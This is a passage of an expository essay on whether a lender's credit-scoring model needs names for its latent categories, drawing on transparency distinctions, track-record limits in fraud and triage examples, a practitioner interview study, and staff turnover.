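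The lender has to give the reasons that actually produced its decision, even if it could offer other good ones. Suppose it writes to each refused applicant, truthfully, that their debts are high for their income, while z1 leads it to approve others with the same debts and income. Each letter looks reasonable, and only someone who compared many decisions would notice the inconsistency. The lender can give the actual reasons without naming z1 if it can trace the score back to meaningful inputs, so on this argument, the categories need names only where tracing fails.

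It is harder to take responsibility for a model without naming its categories. A manager can answer for the decision to use the model by describing the tests it passed and the limits on its use, but can't say why z1 is a fair basis for refusing credit, because nobody has considered the question. Accuracy doesn't make a category fair to use. If eye colour predicted default, many lenders would refuse to use it, but they could make that choice only because they knew the category was eye colour.

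### What exactly is missing

People sometimes assume that being able to see a system is the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it, an assumption that *Seeing without knowing* examines critically. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three kinds of transparency, any of which a system can have without the others:

| Kind of transparency | What a person knows | Example from the lender |
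|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which procedure turns inputs into outputs | The rule that converts an application into a risk |
| Structural | How the code carries out that procedure | How the encoder's program produces z1 |
| Run | What happened on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware | The blank job lengths in March's applications |

To show why the last kind matters, Creel describes telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data. Scientists could understand the procedure and the code perfectly and still get a wrong result.

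The lender's one-line formula can have all three kinds of transparency. A neural encoder usually lacks functional transparency. Staff could trace every multiplication that produces z1, but in a large network they still wouldn't know what rule the network had learned or how much each part contributed. Creel compares several of these problems with those in climate models, where programmers add kludges, small fixes that make the software work but have no principled basis.

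Now suppose the encoder is the simple one, so z1 is just a weighted sum of card use and recent applications. Staff know the whole computation, including the procedure, the code and the data for every run, but z1 still has no name. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people sometimes use "transparency" for an AI model's computational elements and sometimes for the model those elements belong to. By that distinction, the lender has transparency about the computational elements but only partial transparency about the model, because nobody has linked z1 to a trait or situation of real borrowers.

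With the simple encoder this matters little, because staff can substitute the inputs for z1. With a neural encoder, they have neither a name for z1 nor a rule they can understand. A well-tested name would partly fix both problems, because it would also roughly describe the rule the encoder follows. But names don't help with every goal. Creel argues that one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose. To find a faulty data feed, for example, the lender needs only the records of the model's runs.

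### When a track record is enough

A track record shows how well a model predicted past cases, so it justifies further use only if new cases will be similar. It provides the most support when outcomes arrive soon, the population is stable, nobody changes their behaviour to suit the model, and the model's use doesn't alter the outcomes from which it learns. Three common uses meet these conditions to different degrees:

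| Condition | Film recommendation | Card-fraud alerts | Hospital triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive soon | Usually within days | Often within weeks | Often within weeks, but only for the care each patient got |
| The population is stable | Tastes and films change | Spending varies with the season | Illness varies with the season and with outbreaks |
| Nobody adapts to the model | Some film-makers may | Fraudsters do | Staff may change how they record symptoms |
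| Use doesn't alter outcomes | It does, since people tend to watch what they see on screen | It does, since blocked payments can't become fraud losses | It does, since treatment affects who dies |

Film recommendation falls far short of the last condition. If a service never shows a film to people over 60, it will have no evidence that they would enjoy it. But the service can easily collect that evidence by choosing one recommendation in a hundred at random. If it makes ten million recommendations a day, 100,000 of them will be random, and the worst result for a viewer is watching a film they don't enjoy. The service hardly needs to know what its categories mean, though it should check that people enjoy the films and don't just start them.

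A card-fraud model's good record can quickly become outdated because fraudsters adapt. Suppose the model catches 80% of fraud in March, but fraudsters discover that it rarely flags payments under $20, and by May it catches only 55%. Staff can detect the fall without names for the categories, and they can find out what the fraudsters are doing by comparing the missed payments with those the model caught. If they had understood the categories, they might have spotted the weakness before the fraudsters did.

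A triage model can ruin its own training data. Suppose 30% of patients in group A would die on an ordinary ward and 10% in intensive care, while 15% of patients in group B die on the ward. The first version of the model correctly sends group A to intensive care. A year later, the records show death rates of 10% for group A and 15% for group B. A new version trained on those records ranks group B as more urgent and sends group A to the ward, where 30% of them die. As with the asthma patients, a back-test would have missed the error.

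The hospital can't fix this by withholding treatment at random, as the film service could withhold recommendations. But it could run a trial in which some hospitals, chosen at random, use the model and others don't, and then compare death rates. This would test the effect of using the model without anyone having to name a category. A hospital with a successful trial would have better grounds for using its model than one that had named every category but never run a trial. It would still need to monitor the model, and a retrained version might need a new trial.

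The lender is closer to the hospital than to the film service. It waits a year for outcomes, its applicants change with the economy, and some may learn to delay their applications. It also never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a random 500 of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 35% of them defaulted at an average loss of $2,000, the lender would lose $350,000 on those loans, before counting any interest earned on the rest. A large lender might accept that loss to learn how the model performs on people whom ordinary back-tests leave out.

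### What practitioners say they need

Philosophers mostly write about what an organisation owes to outsiders, but the people who build models also worry about their colleagues. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Five worked in banking or finance, including three on credit scoring or credit risk.

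Hong and colleagues sorted the people involved in this work into builders, who make a model; breakers, who look for its faults; and consumers, who use it. They found that, from planning through deployment, interpretability often meant getting people in these roles to compare their ideas of how the model behaved. The interviewees wanted colleagues to trust one another's work as well as the model. Hullman later wrote in *Not being able to say why you see a 2* that she was surprised how many developers thought about interpretability from the start, since researchers often assumed they could add it to a finished model.

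These findings are rather old and come from a small number of interviews. The researchers recruited through acquaintances and chose people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate their models' results, so the interviews can't show how common these concerns are. But they suggest that unnamed categories have a practical drawback that accuracy tests don't measure. If a builder shows a loan officer two equally accurate models with named inputs, the officer may know that one relies on a short-lived marketing campaign. If the models use z1 and z2 instead, the officer can't comment on them until the builder translates them into inputs or examples.

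### When the people who know the model leave

Staff can learn a lot about an unnamed category by working with it. Suppose an analyst has looked after the lender's model for four years. She knows that z1 jumps each January because one supplier sends its December data late. She ignores a high z2 among farm workers in autumn, and she remembers that the rule "review if z1 is above 1" began after a series of bad loans at one branch. She can usually tell when z1 is wrong, even though she has never found a word for it.

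If she leaves, her successor inherits the formula, the back-tests and a list of alarms. In January, her successor may spend a week investigating a jump she would have recognised in a minute, or tighten lending because of it. The review rule becomes a kludge in Creel's sense, since nobody remembers why it exists and so nobody knows whether it is safe to remove.

Organisations lose knowledge about named inputs in the same way, but they can replace it more easily. The lender can hire someone who has worked with late payments for ten years at another bank, and that person can read research on them and ask former colleagues. Nobody outside the lender has worked with its z1. Even the analyst's knowledge may become useless after retraining if the new encoder has no category that behaves like z1.

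Written notes can preserve some of this knowledge. The analyst could describe twenty typical applications with high and low values of z1, list the inputs that change it most, and record what caused each past alarm and why each rule exists. Before she leaves, the lender could give her successor the notes, with the causes of ten old alarms removed, and ask the successor to diagnose those alarms. If the successor gets only three right, the lender should ask the analyst to explain the other seven while she is still there.
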